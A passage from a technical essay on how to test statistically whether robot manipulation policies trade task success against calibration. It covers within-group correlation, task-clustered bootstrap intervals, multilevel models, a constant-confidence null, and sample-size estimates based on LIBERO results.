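| Spatial | +0.8 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Object | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Goal | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| 10 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

By the Brier score, better policies look better in every suite. Dividing by the base-rate score removes the advantage of having few failures, and the sign changes in three suites. (The +1.0 for Spatial depends on a near-tie between MolmoAct and NORA.)

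### Correlation within groups

To use all 16 settings at once without mixing the two comparisons, we can subtract each group's average before correlating. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe this method for psychology experiments that measure each person several times. For success rate $s$ and calibration error $e$ in setting $i$ of group $g$, it gives

$$r = \frac{\sum_{g,i}(s_{gi}-\bar{s}_g)(e_{gi}-\bar{e}_g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,i}(s_{gi}-\bar{s}_g)^2\;\sum_{g,i}(e_{gi}-\bar{e}_g)^2}}.$$

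In one of their examples, 11 people each did four blocks of a visual search task. The correlation between reaction time and accuracy was −0.41 within people but +0.59 across people's averages. Treating the 44 blocks as if they came from 44 people gave +0.38. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that such reversals are more common than psychologists think. They are most likely when researchers draw conclusions about one level, such as individuals, from data at another, such as whole populations.

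For the robots, a group can be one model tested on four suites or one suite tested with four models:

| Group | All 16 settings | Without OpenVLA on suite 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One model across suites | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| One suite across models | −0.51 | −0.04 |

OpenVLA on suite 10 has by far the lowest success rate and the highest ECE. Without that setting, the evidence that better policies are better calibrated on the same tasks disappears, and the evidence that models are better calibrated on easier tasks weakens but remains. A better experiment would need many more policies and environments, so that the result wouldn't depend on any single setting.

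### Choosing a claim and varying the policy

The first step is to decide which of the four claims to test. No experiment can establish claim 4, and the other three require different sets of policies. Testing claim 1 (better models tend to be worse calibrated) requires many independently trained policies. Testing claim 2 (calibration worsens as one model trains) requires saved versions from several training runs. Testing claim 3 (adding a calibration objective lowers success) requires pairs of runs that differ only in the objective.

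The environment should then stay fixed while the policy changes. Every policy should get the same tasks, starting arrangements, camera positions and time limits. Otherwise a policy can look better calibrated because its tasks were easier.

The policies also need to differ widely in success. UniVLA's success rates spanned only four percentage points across the suites, which leaves little variation to correlate with calibration. Bakdash and Marusich list a restricted range as one reason a correlation can be small. Checkpoints from early in training can supply success rates of 30% or 50%, which published robot policies rarely have. But checkpoints from the same run share most of their training history, so they can't be counted as independent policies.

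Researchers should raise the success rate in more than one way, for example by adding demonstrations in one set of runs and training longer in another. If both methods raise success from 60% to 80% but calibration worsens only with longer training, the cause is something about longer training, such as overfitting the demonstrations, rather than the higher success rate.

### One source of confidence, several scores

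Researchers should measure confidence the same way for every policy and choose the method before they see the results, because the choice can reverse a comparison, as it did for UniVLA and OpenVLA. A separate success predictor would make the comparison fairer than token probabilities do, as long as researchers train it the same way and on the same number of attempts for every policy.

For each policy in each environment, I would report the signed gap between mean confidence and mean success, a bias-corrected calibration error, the Brier score relative to the base rate, and AUROC. I would report the first three both before and after recalibration, because recalibration can change how models rank. When Hekler and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with a Vision Transformer, the ranking by ECE reversed after temperature scaling.

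Bias correction can affect which model an engineer picks. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Kumar, Liang and Ma recalibrated an image classifier with different numbers of groups and looked for versions with a calibration error below 0.015. They could confidently choose 100 groups with the corrected estimate but only 15 with the uncorrected one. The 15-group version's forecasts had a 13% higher mean squared error.

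Recalibration should be fitted and tested on separate data, and in robotics that should mean separate tasks. Zollo and Zemel fitted their corrections on a random 20% of trials and tested them on the other 80%, a split that would normally put the same ten tasks in both sets. This shows how well a correction works on familiar tasks, but an engineer deploying a robot in a new kitchen needs to know how well it works on new ones.

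Estimates of success and calibration should also come from different trials. Suppose two policies both have a true success rate of 85% and always report 0.95 confidence. If one happens to succeed in 87% of its trials, its measured ECE falls from about 0.10 to 0.08. Plotting success against ECE from the same trials then shows a downward slope, although the policies have the same true success rate and calibration. Using half the trials for each measurement removes this false correlation.

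### Confidence intervals and resampling by task

Zollo and Zemel used the bootstrap to compute 95% intervals for their calibration scores. They resampled each setting's 500 trials 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recomputed the scores each time. This method has two weaknesses for this purpose.

A bootstrap confidence interval for expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading when calibration is good. Suppose a policy is perfectly calibrated but has a measured ECE of 0.04 because of noise. The bootstrap resamples the noisy data as if it were the true distribution, which adds more noise. Because ECE can't be negative, almost every resample has an ECE above zero, so the interval excludes zero even though the true error is zero.

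In simulations with 100 data points, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should when a model's calibration error was small. Their paper, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, proposes an interval based on a bias-corrected estimate of squared ECE. The random error in that estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the model is calibrated but only $1/\sqrt{n}$ if it isn't, and the interval allows for both cases. It contained the true value about as often as it should.

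The bootstrap and Sun and colleagues' method can lead to different conclusions. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. Their own interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so it did not rule out perfect calibration. Their method applies to the squared version of ECE. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) develops intervals for the absolute version, the main version in the robot study.

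The other weakness is that trials of the same task have correlated results. A robot that struggles with one awkward drawer will probably struggle with it from most of the 50 starting arrangements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about language-model tests with several questions about one passage. A group of results counts as a single observation if they are perfectly correlated, while each result counts in full if they are uncorrelated.

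*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard formula for cases in between. The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+\rho(n-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of trials per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials of the same task. With $\rho=0.1$ and 50 trials per task, the design effect is 5.9, so 500 trials carry as much information as about 85 independent ones. At 85% success, the standard error of the success rate is then 3.9 percentage points instead of 1.6.

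The remedy is to resample whole tasks. Each bootstrap sample draws tasks at random with replacement and keeps all the trials of every task it draws. A comparison of two policies should use the same sampled tasks for both, so that a hard task affects both policies' results.

Ten tasks are too few for clustered standard errors to work well. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and puts the actual false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups when data are scarce.

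Resampling by task is right only if the conclusion is about new tasks. If an engineer only wants to know how a robot will do on these ten tasks, resampling starting arrangements within each task is enough.

### A model with separate slopes

A multilevel model can estimate the effects of the environment and the policy together. It has two stages, and the first estimates success. Let policy $i$ attempt task $k$ in environment $j$ a total of $n$ times and succeed $x_{ijk}$ times. Then

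$$x_{ijk}\sim\text{Binomial}(n,\theta_{ijk}),\qquad \theta_{ijk}\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(d\,\pi_{ij},\;d\,(1-\pi_{ij})\bigr).$$

Here $\theta_{ijk}$ is the policy's chance of success on one task, and $\pi_{ij}$ is its average chance over all tasks of that kind. A large $d$ means the chance of success is similar across tasks. The correlation in the design effect is $\rho = 1/(1+d)$, so $\rho=0.1$ corresponds to $d=9$. With $d=9$ and an average success rate of 85%, the success rates of individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 11 points. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this type to combine tasks of very different sizes, because it reduces the influence of noise from the small ones. A fuller version would add a difficulty term for each task, shared by all policies.

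The second stage relates calibration error $q_{ij}$ to success:

$$q_{ij}=\alpha+\beta_{E}(\bar\pi_{\cdot j}-\bar\pi)+\beta_{P}(\bar\pi_{i\cdot}-\bar\pi)+\beta_{I}(\pi_{ij}-\bar\pi_{i\cdot}-\bar\pi_{\cdot j}+\bar\pi)+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

In this formula, $\bar\pi_{\cdot j}$ is the average success of all policies in environment $j$, $\bar\pi_{i\cdot}$ is the average success of policy $i$ in all environments, and $\bar\pi$ is the overall average. The three slopes answer different questions:

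- $\beta_E$: are policies better calibrated in easier environments?
- $\beta_P$: are more successful policies better calibrated overall?
- $\beta_I$: is a policy better calibrated where it does unusually well, given its overall ability and the environment's difficulty?

The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow calibration error to vary across policies and environments for reasons unrelated to success. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, as is $\varepsilon_{ij}$, which includes the measurement error in $q_{ij}$. If Claim 1 is true, $\beta_P$ should be positive.

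A simple least-squares fit to the 16 uncompressed robot settings gives slopes of −0.60, −0.23 and −0.69 in the order listed. A slope of −0.60 means ECE is 0.06 lower in a suite where the success rate is 10 points higher. But Bakdash and Marusich note that random effects such as $u_i$ and $v_j$ typically need at least five groups, and the robot data have only four models and four suites. The estimates are also fragile, since the correlation behind the third slope is −0.56 with OpenVLA and −0.03 without it.

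### A simulated null of constant confidence

A negative slope doesn't show that better policies know more about their chances, because constant confidence also produces one if it is too high. Researchers therefore need to know what slopes to expect from policies whose confidence contains no information. They can simulate this in four steps:

1. Give each policy a constant confidence, equal to its average over all environments.
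2. Draw new outcomes from the first stage of the multilevel model, with the same tasks and number of trials.
3. Compute every score and fit the second stage, exactly as for the real data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and see whether the real slope falls outside the middle 95% of simulated slopes.

Unlike Zollo and Zemel's constant-confidence control, this null gives a policy the same confidence in every environment, so it tests whether the policy's confidence responds at all to the environment's difficulty.

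A rough version for the robots needs no simulation. Suppose OpenVLA's confidence is always 0.92, MolmoAct's 0.97, NORA's 0.80 and UniVLA's 0.83. These constants are guesses based on the published success rates and ECEs, and they assume that miscalibration within each setting is mostly in one direction. Each model's ECE in a setting is then the distance between its constant and its success rate there, which differs from the published ECE by only 0.02 on average.

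| Suite | Actual correlation of success with ECE | Correlation under constant confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Object | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Goal | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 10 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

So four constants reproduce most of the pattern, including the change of sign between suites. The match is partly circular, because the constants come from the same data. It is also sensitive to small changes in the constants, since raising NORA's from 0.80 to 0.805 lowers the Spatial correlation to +0.4. Still, these 16 settings give little reason to believe in any link between success and calibration beyond the one that follows arithmetically from nearly constant confidence.

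Recalibrating within each environment changes the relationship expected under the null. A constant confidence is then set to each environment's success rate, so its true calibration error is zero everywhere. The measured error still falls as success rises above 50%, because sampling noise shrinks. The simulation has to include the recalibration step to reproduce this.

### Shifted environments

Policies usually do best in environments that resemble their training data, so a test in familiar environments covers the easiest case for calibration. For a robot, shifted environments could have new objects, different lighting, another camera position or unfamiliar instructions. Researchers should fit the recalibration in the familiar environment and keep it fixed in the new ones, because engineers often have no outcomes from a new environment. A second test that refits the recalibration in each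 new environment would show how much of the calibration error refitting could remove.

A good result in a familiar environment may not carry over to a new one, as Tao and colleagues found for ECE rankings and Hekler and colleagues found for recalibration.

Hekler and colleagues used 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, but 95 of them come from applying 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Five levels of blur, for example, are not five independent environments. In the multilevel model, each kind of corruption could be one environment, with severity as an extra predictor. LIBERO's four suites are not fully independent either, because they share a simulator and a robot arm.

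### Trade-off curves for joint training

Claim 3 needs a comparison of whole curves, because every calibration objective has a weight that someone has to choose. Here are invented results for one policy:

| Training | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, then recalibration | 80% | 0.04 |
| Joint, weight 0.1 | 79% | 0.05 |
| Joint, weight 0.5 | 81% | 0.03 |
| Joint, weight 2 | 76% | 0.01 |

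Researchers who tested only a weight of 0.1 would conclude that joint training worsens both success and calibration. If they tested only 0.5, they would find that both improve, and if they tested only 2, they would report a trade-off.

To draw the curve, researchers train policies with a range of loss weights and plot success against calibration error for each. They keep the points that no other point beats on both measures. They also need a curve for ordinary training, which they can draw by varying, for example, the training length or the strength of weight decay, and recalibrating at every point. The jointly trained policies should be recalibrated in the same way, because joint training and recalibration can be combined.

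The two curves are comparable only if both methods use the same amount of computation and the same number of attempts. If joint training takes 20% more computation, ordinary training should get 20% more too. Attempts held out for recalibration count toward the total, because engineers could have used them for training. For real robots, the number of attempts probably matters more than computing time.

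Researchers should choose the best weight on one set of tasks and report its results on another. If they try ten weights and report the best one on the same tasks, part of its advantage will be luck.

### What would count as a conflict

The researchers should write down the result that would count as a conflict before they run the experiment. For the first three claims, it could be:

| Claim | Result that would show a conflict |
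|---|---|
| 1. Better models tend to be worse calibrated | $\beta_P$ is positive after recalibration and above the range of the null |
| 2. Calibration worsens as one model trains | After recalibration, calibration error rises while success is still rising, in most runs |
| 3. Adding a calibration objective lowers success | At equal cost, every weight that improves calibration lowers success |

A conflict between task success and calibration is much less serious if it disappears after recalibration. A loss of success is also much less serious if engineers can avoid it by recalibrating an ordinary policy. AUROC needs a separate test because a policy could become more successful and stay calibrated while its confidence gets worse at distinguishing failures from successes.

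Researchers should also set the smallest effect they would care about. For claim 1, that might be a rise of 0.02 in calibration error for every 10-point rise in success, which is a slope of 0.2. If the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the experiment has ruled out a conflict of that size. An interval from −0.5 to 0.5 also contains zero, but it includes 0.2, so a conflict of that size remains possible.

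Testing every pair of policies separately will produce false conflicts. Four policies make six pairs, so testing them on four suites takes 24 comparisons, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies standard corrections across all the comparisons, including those a researcher might not report.

### How many trials, tasks and policies

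Extra trials of the same tasks soon stop helping. With a within-task correlation of 0.1, the design effect gives these effective sample sizes:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 85 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 98 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 263 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Spreading the original 500 trials over 50 tasks instead of ten triples the effective sample size, while running ten times as many trials on the same ten tasks increases it only slightly. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same task, which a pilot study should estimate first.

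Comparing the success rates of two specific policies takes more trials than most robot studies run. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 80% requires about 900 independent trials per policy. A drop to 82% requires about 2,400, and a drop to 84% more than 20,000. If both policies are tested from the same starting arrangements and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the 900 trials fall to about 450. *evalci* can run this calculation by simulation, with a setting for how much the two models' easy and hard items overlap.

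Measuring calibration error requires a similar number of trials. At 85% success with 12 groups, reducing the noise floor of ordinary ECE to 0.02 takes about 2,400 trials.

For claims 2 and 3, the number of training runs can matter more than the number of trials. Fan and colleagues' language-model baselines varied by about one point of accuracy between seeds. If both arms vary that much, detecting a one-point loss takes about 18 pairs of runs, and detecting a three-point loss takes about five. Most of the studies of calibration rewards used one to three seeds.

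For claim 1, the sample size is the number of independently trained policies. Detecting a correlation of 0.7 between success and calibration error takes about 14 policies, 0.5 takes about 30, and 0.3 takes about 85. Testing whether policies are better calibrated in easier environments takes the same numbers of environments. Bakdash and Marusich's formula for the number of independent comparisons assumes that each group contains different people, but here the same policies appear in every environment. For 30 environments with the same 30 policies in each, the formula would therefore be far too optimistic, giving 30 × 29 − 1 = 869 degrees of freedom.

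A reasonable test of claim 1 would therefore use 30 policies in 30 environments, with 50 tasks per environment and 10 trials per task. That is 450,000 attempts, about 40 times as many as Zollo and Zemel ran. If each attempt takes one minute, 100 simulators could finish in just over three days, while a single physical robot would have to run continuously for about ten months.
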